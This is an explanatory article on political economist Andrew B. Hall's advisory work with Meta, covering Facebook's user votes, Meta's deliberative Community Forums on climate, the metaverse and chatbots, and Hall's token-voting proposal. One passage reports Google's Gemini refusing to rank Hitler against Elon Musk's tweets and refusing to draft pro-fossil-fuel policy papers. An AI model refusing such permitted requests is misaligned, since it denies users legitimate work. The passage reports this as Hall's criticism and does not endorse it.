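# Andrew B. Hall's work with Meta on Community Forums and user deliberation

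## Hall's role at Meta and the company's first experiments with user decisions, 2009 to 2022

Andrew B. Hall is a political economist at Stanford University who advised Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on governance and strategy for eight years. During that time Meta began to hold Community Forums, in which a sample of the public learns about a question on the company's products, discusses it and gives its views. Most of the forums used a method from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin and Alice Siu lead. Earlier, from 2009 to 2012, Facebook had let all its users vote on its terms of service. Both attempts address the problem that a private company writes rules for billions of people who have no obvious way to take part. Hall has encouraged such attempts but has also criticised the forums, chiefly for leaving every decision with Meta.

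### An adviser from political science

Hall studies elections and the design of political institutions. He studied classics and economics at Stanford, earned a doctorate in political science at Harvard in 2015, and is now a professor at Stanford's Graduate School of Business and a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at the university. According to the business school's profile *Andrew B. Hall* (2024), he first drew wide attention with a paper on primaries for the US House of Representatives between 1980 and 2010. When an extremist beat a more moderate candidate in the primary, the party's chance of winning the seat fell by 35 to 54 percentage points. In his book *Who Wants to Run?* (2019), he argues that polarisation stems less from voters than from the job of legislator, which has become so unattractive that moderates don't run.

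Hall began working for Meta in December 2017, according to his CV. The end date is less clear. In December 2025, the biography on a16z crypto's *Andrew Hall* page still listed him as an adviser to Meta's Wearables Business Group (a16z crypto is a venture investor's crypto arm, which he also advises). By September 2026, the Hoover Institution described his work for Meta in the past tense, saying he had advised the company on governance and strategy for eight years, first in global affairs and later in wearables. That would put the end at about the end of 2025. His Stanford GSB faculty page, *Andrew B. Hall*, still listed him as a Meta adviser in July 2026, but faculty pages are often out of date.

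After the 2016 presidential election, Facebook's senior leaders wanted to know whether the platform had affected democracy. Hall advised them on questions such as whether to allow political advertisements and whether to fact-check them. He came to think these were "decisions the public should help to make", as he told Stanford GSB. He then began helping Facebook and other platforms work out how the public might do so, though the details of his later work in this period are less clear.

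None of this ties Hall to a particular Community Forum. In a January 2026 post excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall* (2026), he wrote that at Meta he had helped design "both crowdsourced and expert-driven oversight" of content moderation. That broader claim could include the forums, but the excerpt doesn't mention them. The accounts of the 2022 forums that Meta and its partners published don't mention Hall either. The people who spoke publicly for Meta on the subject were Brent Harris, its vice president of governance, and Kris Rose, its head of governance insights, whom Democracy Technologies interviewed about the programme. It is fair to say that Hall advised Meta on public participation while the forums took shape, but these sources don't show that he designed them.

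### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information after they left the site. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos recount in *A Democracy called Facebook?* that users and privacy organisations protested and the company backed down. On 26 February Facebook (2009) announced that it would post proposed policy changes, invite comments, and hold a vote if enough users showed interest. The result would bind the company if more than 30 percent of active registered users took part, and would otherwise be advisory. Facebook excluded decisions about products and their timing from the scheme.

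Facebook came to define "enough interest" as 7,000 comments and an active user as anyone who had logged in during the previous thirty days. It held the first vote in April 2009 without applying the comment threshold. The vote concerned the new governing documents, which contained the voting rules. The Minnesota Daily reported 665,654 votes, nearly three quarters of them in favour. With 200 million active users, a binding result needed 60 million votes. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009) reported that Facebook adopted the documents anyway. Its general counsel, Ted Ullyot, also said that the company would lower the turnout threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. The article quoted researchers who had already dismissed the exercise as "democracy theatre".

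The threshold was still 30 percent when Schrage (2012), in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, opened a second vote in June 2012, but Facebook now had more than 900 million users. Elliot Schrage, who ran communications and public policy, added that the company would soon review the whole process because Facebook had grown, had gone public and now answered to regulators. According to the company statement preserved on the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* page, 342,632 people voted, 297,883 of them to keep the existing policies. Turnout was about 0.038 percent of 900 million users, or one in 2,600, and Facebook adopted its changes.

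That November the company proposed to abolish voting. Schrage (2012) argued in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* that the 7,000-comment trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. The argument had some merit, since the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems had set up a website to gather the comments for the June vote, and many users had pasted in a ready-made text. The proposal went to a vote in December, and Schrage (2012) reported in *Our Site Governance Vote* that 589,141 of 668,872 voters wanted to keep the existing documents, including their voting rights. That was the largest number of voters Facebook ever got, but it was still far below the threshold, and the company ended the votes.

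| Vote | Active users | Votes cast | Turnout | Needed to bind | Outcome | Facebook's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 665,654 | 0.33% | 60 million | 74% for the new documents | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 342,632 | 0.038% | 270 million | 87% against the changes | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | 1.06 billion | 668,872 | 0.063% | 318 million | 88% against the changes | Adopted them and ended voting |

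Hall attributes low participation to the reason people open Facebook, which is to see what their friends are doing. "It's passive consumption time," he told Kiger (2023), in *Inside a Government Where People Are Paid to Vote*. Few users want to spend that time on a hard question of governance. He also warns that if hardly anyone takes part, the few who do may be people with an agenda. He points to political extremists who volunteer as moderators of online forums to push the forums towards fringe views. In his account, low participation followed by capture is very common in online governance.

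Engelmann and colleagues put more of the blame on Facebook. They used topic-modelling software, which groups texts by the words they share, on 5,269 user comments from around the time of the final vote. One of the main themes was that people hadn't known about the vote. Some found the company's notice in a spam folder the day after voting closed. They argue that Facebook could have done better, since an experiment on 61 million of its users during the 2010 congressional elections had shown that messages on the site could raise turnout at the polls. They also object that users could only accept or reject an entire document, and that the 30 percent rule was unrealistic from the start.

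The two explanations are compatible, and the turnout figures don't support one over the other. Facebook says it publicised the December vote by email and in news feeds, and the number of voters nearly doubled from June. But a binding result in June would have required almost 800 times as many voters, and it is hard to imagine any notice raising turnout that much for a vote on a privacy policy. The 2012 votes are also weak evidence of capture. Schrems showed that a small organised group could trigger a vote, but his was a privacy campaign, not a fringe one, and nobody knows how the other 99.96 percent of users would have voted.

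### Choosing participants by lottery

Sortition, or choosing decision-makers or advisers by lot, offers a way around both of Hall's problems. Ancient Athens filled public offices this way. *Government... by lottery?*, a November 2024 a16z crypto podcast episode with Hall as a guest, names Meta among the technology companies that have revived the practice. Organisers pick a small number of people by lottery and work to get them to attend, so activists cannot simply choose to take part, as they can in an open vote. A few thousand people can also spend a weekend on a question that a billion people would not make time for.

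The number of participants can be small because the precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. With 1,000 people, a percentage will usually fall within about three points of the true figure, whether the population is a million users or a billion. Meta's selection is less strict than a pure lottery because polling firms recruit people so that the group resembles the population, and those who agree to spend a weekend discussing platform rules may still differ from those who decline. Good sampling also does not give a forum any authority. Facebook promised to follow the results of its user votes under certain conditions, but the company made no such promise for the forums that replaced them.

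### The 2022 climate pilots

Meta first tried the idea on climate content. It hired the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a policy consultancy, which ran three online assemblies between February and April 2022. Meta reports that 257 people took part, from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. According to Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance*, they met over two weekends and could question outside experts and Facebook staff.

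The question concerned posts that mislead without making a claim a fact-checker could call false, for example by casting general doubt on climate scientists. At the end, participants voted on four options that the organisers had drawn up for Meta: inform users, for instance with a label; reduce the spread of such posts; ban them; or do nothing. BIT found that informing users ranked first in all three assemblies. Participants generally opposed reducing the spread of posts because they thought it would stifle discussion. Americans disagreed sharply about the worst option, with some most opposed to a ban and others to doing nothing, but people across the political spectrum could accept labels and links.

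Three things limit how much this agreement shows. Informing users was the mildest of the three ways to act. The organisers had given participants no evidence on which options work, as BIT acknowledged. Some participants also had trouble telling misleading posts from false ones, and the question depended on that distinction. Still, the assemblies did show that strangers in five countries could discuss a contested subject politely and reach a conclusion.

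In a survey afterwards, 80 percent of participants said that users like them should have a say in policy. A clear majority wanted Meta to use similar assemblies for other decisions, but their support depended on Meta acting on what users recommended. When BIT asked Meta what it would do, the company listed work already under way to inform people about climate change, including new tools and continued support for an existing information page. This work was in line with the recommendation, but it is much less clear that the recommendation caused any of it.

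### How a Deliberative Poll works

Meta used a Deliberative Poll for its next forum. This method surveys a representative sample, lets participants read about the issues, discuss them and question experts, and then surveys the participants again. The climate pilots had been citizens' assemblies, which end in a collective recommendation. A Deliberative Poll does not require participants to agree, and its results are their individual answers and how much those answers changed.

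Polling firms recruit the sample, and Meta says it helps with devices, internet access and childcare so that people without them can take part. Everyone answers a questionnaire before the event, then receives briefing material that sets out each proposal with arguments for and against. Outside advisers check the material for balance before it goes out.

The discussions take place by video in groups of eight to ten. Stanford's software moderates them. It manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who have stayed quiet, steps in when someone is abusive and moves the group through the agenda. Near the end of a session, each group chooses questions for the experts, who answer them in a plenary session. The experts should disagree with one another. Group discussions and plenaries alternate. Afterwards, the participants fill in the first questionnaire again.

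A control group answers the same questionnaires at the same two times without deliberating. Opinions can shift over a few weeks for other reasons, such as a news story, and the control group gives an estimate of that change. If support for a proposal rises by 12 points among participants and by 2 points in the control group, deliberation accounts for about 10 points, provided that the two groups were alike to begin with.

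### The 2022 metaverse forum

In November 2022, Harris announced the forums in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* as a new method for making decisions at Meta. The first would deal with bullying and harassment in the metaverse, the company's term for shared virtual reality spaces. Its recommendations would be non-binding, but Meta promised to publish the results, a response and an explanation of any action it took.

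The forum took place that December, with BIT and the Deliberative Democracy Lab as partners. Meta reports a sample of 6,488 people from 32 countries, who deliberated in 23 languages, and a control group of similar size that did not deliberate. The agenda had 56 proposals. The hardest concerned how far the platform's owner should police members-only spaces, which people join by consent and where they may expect privacy.

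Participants supported more intervention after deliberating than before, according to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab*. Support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59 to 71 percent. For spaces with repeated bullying, support for acting against their creators rose from 57 to 67 percent, and support for making creators take a course in moderation rose from 67 to 78 percent. The share who wanted users to receive a warning on entering such a space rose from 76 to 85 percent.

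Harsher measures received less support. Support ended at 43 percent for removing the spaces and 45 percent for banning their creators from opening new ones. The lab also lists a ban on earning money from the spaces as a punishment participants declined to endorse, although a majority, 54 percent, supported it in the end. Support for these penalties rose by four to seven points, so participants became more willing overall to have the platform intervene, but most still did not support the severest measures.

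These figures show how participants changed, without subtracting the change in the control group. Some of the changes look larger as percentages than as averages. On the proposal about video, the mean answer on a scale from 0 to 10 moved from 6.8 to 7.3, which suggests that many people shifted slightly and few switched sides. Participants also learned some facts, improving their scores on nine factual questions by about ten percentage points.

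The participants were willing to do the work that almost nobody had done for Facebook's votes, and they liked the experience. Some 82 percent would recommend the event to Meta as a way to make decisions, and 79 percent were confident that Meta would take the results seriously, which was close to the condition that the climate participants had set.

By the following summer, it was already in dispute how democratic the metaverse forum had been. Aviv Ovadya, a technologist who had argued for this kind of "platform democracy" and had seen Meta's process from the inside, thought the forum was a valuable proof of concept. But in the extract of *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI* (Ovadya, 2023) that The Living Library published, he wrote that a truly democratic process would have to give participants more power and do more of its work in public. He also noted in the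 article that Meta had publicly committed to a similar process for generative AI, which became the 2023 chatbot forum.

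## The 2023 forum on AI chatbots

In June 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced a forum on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. He wrote in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* that companies build "values" into these systems, and that those values should reflect viewpoints from across society. The forum took place on 28 and 29 October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, were not yet in wide use, so the results show what people thought at the time about chatbots that answer questions and make conversation.

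Sources number Meta's forums differently, so dates are a safer way to identify them. In *Navigating the Future of AI*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab counts the 2023 forum as Meta's second. BIT also counts the 2022 climate pilots, which makes the 2023 forum the third. The lab's announcement *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* concerns the October 2024 forum, which was the second on generative AI.

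### Organisers and participants

The guiding question was "What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users?" Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the topics together with the Stanford lab, according to Democracy Technologies, which sent an observer. Meta also picked the four countries. On the first day, participants discussed how chatbots should offer guidance and advice, and on the second, how chatbots should interact with people and help people interact with each other.

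The partners describe their roles differently. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) write in Stanford's final report, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, that the design followed the Deliberative Polling model under the lab's direction, in collaboration with BIT and Meta. BIT says it "designed and delivered" the forum. At the least, Stanford supplied the method, the discussion software and the survey analysis, while BIT created educational material and analysed a sample of the discussions. Hall is not among the nine contributors to Stanford's report.

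The polling firm YouGov recruited participants from its online panels, which people join by choice. It interviewed about 16,300 people, of whom 5,476 said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and kept the other 1,502 as a control group. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the assignment as random. 1,545 people took part: 414 in Spain, 402 in Germany, 393 in the United States and 336 in Brazil. The organisers had planned for about 200 in each country. Another 1,108 people completed the control surveys.

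Participants received a 50-page information pack and could discuss 38 proposals. They met in groups of about 8 to 12, in their own country's language, and then questioned a panel of six experts. Each day's session lasted about three hours. Because YouGov recruited each national sample separately, Chang and colleagues treat the event as four independent deliberations.

Stanford's software again moderated the groups, giving each speaker up to 45 seconds. Many people didn't realise they could end their turn early, so the groups spent a lot of time in silence. While an observer from Democracy Technologies was watching, some participants kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated prompts. Other exchanges went better. On romantic relationships with chatbots, one participant who saw no problem cited the film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with a voice assistant. Another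 found the idea creepy, then wondered whether it might be less harmful than prostitution.

The software also doesn't correct false statements. Stanford's guidelines tell human moderators not to correct them either, and advise them to intervene as little as possible, as Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong explain in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026). Meta expects the experts to deal with misinformation in the question sessions, which can work only if the false claim reaches them.

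### Findings

Participants were fairly positive about AI and became more so after deliberation. They would accept chatbot features such as human-like behaviour and a memory of past conversations, provided that the user knew about them. The table gives the percentage in favour before and after deliberation, as reported by Chang and colleagues.

| Proposal or opinion | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
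|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 77.6 → 81.7 | 56.4 → 61.0 | 65.8 → 74.6 | 49.8 → 54.4 |
| Chatbots should be as human-like as possible, if the user is informed | 52.7 → 63.4 | 53.3 → 57.9 | 45.9 → 61.5 | 47.1 → 51.7 |
| The same, even if the user is not informed | 27.2 → 23.6 | 17.1 → 14.8 | 18.0 → 18.8 | 23.4 → 18.7 |
| Chatbots should use past conversations, if the user is informed | 78.0 → 77.6 | 77.0 → 74.4 | 73.1 → 84.4 | 67.2 → 74.5 |
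| The same, if the user can also see and delete the history | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |
| The same, even if the user is not informed | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
| Chatbots should use data such as online activity to personalise | 69.6 → 65.0 | 32.6 → 32.1 | 56.5 → 58.5 | 46.6 → 43.4 |
| The same, with the user's permission | 83.9 → 83.2 | 58.6 → 58.4 | 71.6 → 79.6 | 67.7 → 70.6 |
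| Informed users may use chatbots in any way, including romantic relationships | 37.6 → 37.7 | 25.7 → 37.2 | 30.1 → 37.2 | 37.1 → 36.6 |

Almost everyone wanted chatbots to disclose that they are chatbots, but people disagreed about how often. Support for a reminder with every reply fell from 34 to 19 percent among Americans and from 22 to 6 percent in Spain. Periodic reminders and a single notice at registration gained support in all four countries, though neither reached a majority in any of them. By the end, only 3 to 5 percent thought disclosure was unnecessary.

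By the end of the forum, majorities in every country supported all three proposed kinds of source: scientific work and major news outlets, global authorities such as the World Health Organization, and the user's own national organisations. Support for national organisations rose most in Germany (from 42 to 51 percent) and the United States (from 48 to 59 percent). Participants were less trusting when asked whose perspectives a chatbot should present. Support for drawing on national organisations regardless of their human rights record fell from 54 to 44 percent in Brazil and stayed below 40 percent elsewhere. When the proposal excluded views that conflict with human rights, final support ranged from 61 to 70 percent.

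Some opinions hardly changed. Using people's online activity remained twice as popular in Brazil as in Germany, and no country's average support for it changed significantly, with or without the user's permission. Before the forum, Americans under 45 were about 20 to 40 points more willing than older Americans to let people use chatbots for romance, for any legal purpose or for help with their human relationships. Deliberation narrowed these gaps only a little.

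The share of Germans who would let informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose by 11.5 points, but opposition stayed at about 50 percent. Most of the new support corresponds to a fall in "don't know" answers, from 13 to 5 percent, and the rest to a smaller middle group. Among Americans, the share who saw a positive impact from AI rose, but so did awareness of its faults. The share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data went from 57 to 69 percent.

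### Subtracting the control group's change

The share of Americans who saw a positive impact rose from 49.8 percent before the forum to 54.4 percent after it, a statistically significant increase. But Chang and colleagues publish no control-group figure for that question, so readers cannot tell how much of the 4.6-point increase came from the forum. They do publish control-group figures for 36 of the proposals, including the use of past conversations without informing the user.

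On that proposal, the average American participant went from 5.11 to 4.15 on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), a change of −0.96. The control group went from 5.14 to 4.77, a change of −0.37. The difference-in-differences is the participants' change minus the control group's:

−0.96 − (−0.37) = −0.59

Using unrounded figures, Chang and colleagues calculate a difference of −0.595, which is significant at the 1 percent level, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times if the forum had no effect. The forum therefore accounts for about three fifths of the fall in support. The rest would probably have happened anyway, perhaps because answering a survey makes people think about a question.

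For other results, participants' views changed only slightly more than the control group's. German participants' support for human-like chatbots that don't inform the user fell by 0.69 points, but the German control group's support fell by 0.50 without any deliberation, and the difference of 0.19 is not significant. Support for this proposal fell significantly among participants in all four countries, but the drop was significantly larger than the control group's only in Brazil.

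Across the 36 proposals and four countries, 30 of the 144 such comparisons are significant at the 5 percent level: 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. If deliberation had no effect, about seven would be significant by chance. So the forum did change opinions, but on most proposals there is no clear sign of an effect. The best-supported effects concern the use of past conversations. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, participants' support fell for using them without the user's knowledge and rose for using them when users can see and delete their history. Both shifts were significantly larger than in the control group. The changes in Germany were in the same direction but were not significant.

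Meta described the changes in stronger terms. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Jennifer Broxmeyer, a governance director at the company, wrote that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%" and often moved towards consensus. The only change of that size in Stanford's results was on a factual question. The share of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or make things up, rose by 20.5 percentage points. The largest shifts on proposals were about 16 points. Broxmeyer also wrote that deliberation increased agreement with using past conversations if people are informed. Agreement rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany.

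The claim about consensus is partly right. Goyal and colleagues found that participants' answers became less spread out on 40 of 44 questions. But the control group's answers did so on 43 of the 44, so most of the convergence may come from answering the same survey twice. The spread typically narrowed somewhat more among participants, by 9.3 percent compared with 5.8 percent in the control group.

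Goyal and colleagues also measured how much people's positions relative to one another changed between the two surveys. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group, and participants' rankings changed more on 93 percent of the questions. These medians mean that, in a pair of people, the one who supported a proposal more strongly at first still did so afterwards about 66 percent of the time among participants and 69 percent in the control group. The effect is consistent but small. The change within the control group is more surprising because it suggests that many people's views on chatbots were not very settled in the first place.

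### Who turned up

Randomly assigning people makes two groups similar at the start, but it can't keep them similar when people drop out at different rates. Only 39 percent of the people invited to the forum were included in the results, compared with 74 percent of the control group, who only had to fill in another survey. The forum participants were all willing to give up a weekend to discuss chatbots, while the control group also included people who had said they were interested but would not have come.

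This seems to have done little harm in Brazil, Spain and the United States, where the two groups' starting opinions differed significantly on only three, two and one of the proposals respectively. In Germany they differed on 13 of 36. Chang and colleagues answer that the differences were small and that both groups were on the same side of each issue. That is reasonable for the broad picture of German opinion but less so for the estimated effects. Five of Germany's eight significant effects are on proposals where the groups already differed at the start. On four of these, the participants moved towards the control group's starting position, and on the fifth the control group moved towards theirs. If chance had produced part of the initial gap, some of that movement would have happened without deliberation.

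Few people dropped out entirely once they had arrived. Gelauff and colleagues count 1,602 people whom the organisers assigned to at least one discussion room, 57 more than in the final results. But those people spent an average of about two hours in the rooms, compared with the 3.8 hours scheduled for a typical participant. Many must have missed sessions or left early, and the published totals don't show who they were.

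The participants may also have been more interested in AI than the populations they were meant to represent. Chang and colleagues say that the results are generalisable to each country's population because YouGov weighted the answers to match it on characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this weighting doesn't correct for an interest in AI. About 60 percent of participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the forum, which seems high for autumn 2023. American users were 20 to 30 points more favourable than non-users to letting people use chatbots in any way they like. If only 30 percent of American adults had used chatbots, for example, a gap of 25 points would have inflated support for that proposal by 7 or 8 points.

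### Briefing material and the choice of questions

Because the first survey came before the briefing, the measured effect combines the effects of the briefing, the discussions and the experts. If the briefing had favoured one side, its influence would appear in the results as an effect of deliberation, and comparison with the control group would not reveal it. To separate the briefing's effect from that of deliberation, the organisers would have needed another group that read the material without discussing it, or several groups that received different versions.

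To guard against bias, an advisory committee vetted the material and provided many of the experts, although Stanford's report does not name its members. Meta describes the education in its forums as objective and unbiased. In the lab's announcement, Fishkin says that participants weighed the pros and cons of each proposal and heard from "competing experts". The public event page also covered both sides, mentioning gains in efficiency as well as misuse, job losses and dependence on the technology. None of this suggests that anyone tried to manipulate the participants, but balance is hard to judge from a list of arguments, because one side's arguments may be more vivid or better written.

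Some of the proposals had leading wording. Participants considered, for example, whether a chatbot should use their past conversations "to offer the best user experience". Majorities of 56 to 71 percent supported another proposal, which would let chatbots use "conversational tactics" to draw out people's deepest thoughts and feelings "to offer the greatest potential support", if the user is informed. Support would probably have been lower if the proposal had mentioned that a company might also want this information to keep people talking or to sell advertising.

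Small changes in wording affected the results. After deliberating, 64 percent of Brazilian participants agreed that users should be free to interact with chatbots in any legal way they want, whether or not they are informed. Only 38 percent agreed that informed users should be able to use them in any way they like, "including romantic relationships", and 78 percent wanted chatbots trained to limit conversations to friendly companionship. A company could cite these figures to support either a permissive or a restrictive policy.

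The choice of questions set a broader limit. Canning Malkin, a researcher on citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that public bodies often place a "ceiling" on deliberation by choosing its topic before they select any participants. In the outlet's view, the involvement of private firms complicates the problem further. Meta says a topic should be significant, difficult and broad, and the behaviour of chatbots meets all three criteria. But the proposals in Stanford's report presuppose that companies will offer chatbots. None addresses whether Meta should put them into its apps, what it may earn from them or whether children should have access.

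Chang and colleagues do not discuss these problems under "Limitations". The limitation they name there is that their report is mainly quantitative, with the analysis of participants' reasoning still to come. They also defend the value of opinions that did not change, since people kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This is a fair defence of the answers people gave, but it does not address what the survey left out. Although participants could ask the experts about other matters, the survey recorded their views only on what the organisers chose to include.

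## Hall's assessment in 2023 and 2024: a first step without stakes, memory or binding power

In November 2023, three weeks after the forum on chatbots met and before Stanford published its analysis, Hall told Kiger that rewarding users with digital tokens for voting would have considerable advantages over recruiting them to deliberate and make recommendations. He made the case more fully in early 2024, in an article for the technology news site VentureBeat.

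Hall was responding to a controversy over Gemini, Google's AI system, which had produced pictures of America's founding fathers with the wrong race or gender. He complained that Gemini also refused to say that Hitler was worse than Elon Musk's tweets, or to write policy documents in favour of fossil fuels. He feared that unaccountable employees of private companies would decide which ideas people may express. He didn't want governments to decide either, although he accepted that they should regulate AI for safety and fairness, which left the users. In a later interview with the Hoover Institution, he explained why such a comic episode worried him. If everyone came to work through one company's AI, whoever ran the company could impose their values on what people do with it.

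The argument moves quickly from ruling out companies and governments to choosing users. Another candidate is the public as a whole, including people who never use a chatbot but are affected by it. Hall describes the forums as samples of users, but the 2023 chatbot forum sampled national populations and included many people who had never used a chatbot.

It is unclear whether Hall wrote before or after Stanford released the forum's results in April 2024. A technology blog reposted the opening of his article that month, under the title *How to keep humans in charge of AI* (2024). He doesn't mention the results, but they would hardly have changed his case, which is about how the forums work, not what participants concluded. He mistakenly writes that Meta announced its AI forum in 2022 and that OpenAI followed six months later with a similar project. Meta announced that forum in June 2023, a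 month after OpenAI's announcement. He was probably thinking of Meta's general announcement of Community Forums in November 2022.

### Cost, stakes, memory and power

Hall called the experiments at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic "great first steps". His first complaint was that recruiting representative samples is expensive, though he gave no figure. Aviv Ovadya, the technologist who later observed the metaverse forum, had described assemblies chosen by lottery as comparatively inexpensive in the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021). Hall's own model for a better system is a reward scheme that gave out tokens worth nearly $28 million. For that money, Meta could have spent about $18,000 on each of the 1,545 people in the chatbot forum. The scheme reached more than 300,000 users at about $90 each, so Hall's complaint is reasonable if the aim is to involve as many people as possible,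 but a forum is probably a cheaper way to learn what the public thinks after some reflection.

Hall also objected that the recruits have no "skin in the game", and so lack strong incentives to understand the issues and decide well. The low attendance in the chatbot forum's discussion rooms offers some support for this objection, although participants did learn about the technology.

It is also doubtful that a mass vote would give people a better reason to study. In Hall, *Governance FAQs*, a guide for blockchain projects, he uses a standard formula for a person's inclination to vote:

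(chance that one's vote changes the outcome × value of the outcome) − cost of voting + psychological rewards

One person among 400 has a small chance of changing a forum's result, while one voter among millions has almost none. Tokens can make up for this by paying people to vote, but they give holders a reason to vote well only if the tokens' value depends on the decision. This may be true of a blockchain project, whose tokens can lose value if holders govern it badly. Hall suggests that AI companies use credits for computing time, but a credit buys the same amount of computing whatever users decide about, for example, whether the model may write satire about politicians.

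Hall complains that each assembly meets only once, so nobody builds up expertise in governance. That is true of the participants, but Meta and its partners gain experience with every forum, which adds to the advantage they already have from choosing the topics and writing the proposals. A company could still choose members by lottery but have them serve for a year or two, replacing them in stages. Lobbyists would then have time to find and court them, which is much harder with a group that disbands after a weekend.

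Hall's most important demand is that users' votes should bind the platform. He is right that the forums lacked this power, because Meta had said in advance that the metaverse recommendations would be non-binding. But this was Meta's choice, and a company could just as well promise to obey an assembly chosen by lottery. Hall adds that no technology platform has tried the kind of voting system he wants. Facebook's user votes came close, but the company wrote the texts put to a vote, and Hall wants users to make proposals as well as vote on them.

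### Hall's alternative

Hall would first reduce the number of decisions made centrally. A company would release an open-source base model, and newspapers, religious groups, governments or individual users could fine-tune it (train it further) to reflect their own values and limits. People would then pick the version they preferred, and the company would rarely have to act as an "arbiter of truth".

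Van Rijmenam, in *Democratizing AI*, replied that such a market could create ever more personal filter bubbles, in which people see only views like their own. Writing about social media in the Belfer Center paper, Ovadya had argued more broadly that few people change the settings a platform offers them, and that individual choice doesn't solve collective problems. Someone who avoids sensational content still lives in a society with people who seek it out.

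Hall accepts that choice can't settle everything, because some content is so objectionable that a company can't allow it in any version it offers. Someone has to set central guardrails for such content. Child sexual abuse material is an easy case because it is already illegal. His harder examples include slurs that offend only in some contexts, possibly defamatory satire of real people, pornography, and support for groups that some call terrorists and others freedom fighters. Users would propose rules on such matters, debate them and vote, and the company would have to comply.

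He draws four lessons from blockchain projects for how to run these votes:

- Voting power should come from tokens that are useful on the platform, such as credits for computing time.
- Users should be able to delegate their tokens to "validated experts", who would vote for them and explain each vote in public.
- People who build up a record of meaningful participation should earn more tokens, to vote with or to spend.
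- A constitution should fix which proposals users may make, who has how much voting power, and when the company may use a veto.

A company could begin with a few decisions and add more over time, but Hall insists that it must eventually give up the power to set central guardrails.

The hardest question for the constitution to settle would be how much control the company keeps. Hall would exclude proposals that break the law or "unduly impinge on the platform's business". He had told Kiger that companies could limit the votes to matters of social consequence that aren't core to the business. But for a company that sells a chatbot, what the chatbot may say is close to the core of the business. A rule on sexual content could drive away customers or advertisers, and a company that wanted to avoid the vote could invoke the exception. There are similar problems with who validates the experts and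 who decides whether participation was meaningful. If the company does both, it regains much of the influence it was supposed to give up.

### The Optimism study

Hall's main evidence in VentureBeat is a working paper he wrote with Eliza Oak, then a doctoral student at Yale. They studied Optimism, a project that makes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain more efficient. Its users govern it through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which members vote on proposals and many of the rules are written in computer code. Optimism has two chambers. In the Token House, votes depend on how many of the project's OP tokens a member holds, while each member of the Citizens' House has one vote. Together, the chambers control a treasury that Kiger put at $4 billion in tokens, as well as technical upgrades and penalties for misconduct.

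On 9 February 2023, Optimism distributed 11.7 million OP in an "airdrop", a free handout of tokens to users. In *Did OP Airdrop 2 Increase Governance Engagement?*, Hall and Oak list how Optimism divided the tokens. The last column below is calculated from their figures and the total value of nearly $28 million.

| Reason for the reward | Tokens | Addresses | Average per address |
|---|---|---|---|
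| Having delegated votes | 6.8 million | 57,204 | about $280 |
| Having used the network | 2.5 million | 280,057 | about $21 |
| Four bonuses | 2.4 million | 161,759 | about $35 |

Users had known an airdrop was coming, but not when, or which behaviour it would reward. This let Hall and Oak treat it as a natural experiment, using data on about 1.2 million users. They first compared the number of tokens users delegated each day before and after the announcement. Delegation jumped, partly because some people began delegating for the first time.

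Hall and Oak then asked whether people who received more tokens went on to participate more. They controlled for earlier delegation, because the largest rewards went to people who had delegated most and would probably have continued anyway. The remaining differences in reward came mainly from network use and the bonuses. Larger rewards still led to more delegation, especially to other people, and to more voting. The effect on delegation was greater among people who had held few tokens.

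Hall and Oak call the effects large and strong but leave cost-effectiveness as an open question. Their summary contains no effect sizes, so readers can't work out what an extra vote cost. The first of their two comparisons is more convincing because the jump came immediately after a surprise announcement. In the second, heavy users of the network may simply have been more committed to Optimism, and controlling for past delegation would remove only part of that difference.

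It is also unclear what the extra activity meant. Hall and Oak worried that people might delegate mindlessly to collect rewards, and they answered that voting also rose, although the airdrop had rewarded only delegation. This only partly answers the worry, because Hall had explained to Kiger that Optimism kept its criteria secret and might reward other kinds of participation later, so a user who wanted the next airdrop had good reason to vote as well. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effects of Retroactive Rewards on Participating in Online Governance*, reasonably concluded that rewards raise participation "at least temporarily". Hall called Optimism a "proof of concept", but it shows only that tokens can bring people into online governance, not that those people make good decisions.

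### Delegates who seldom vote

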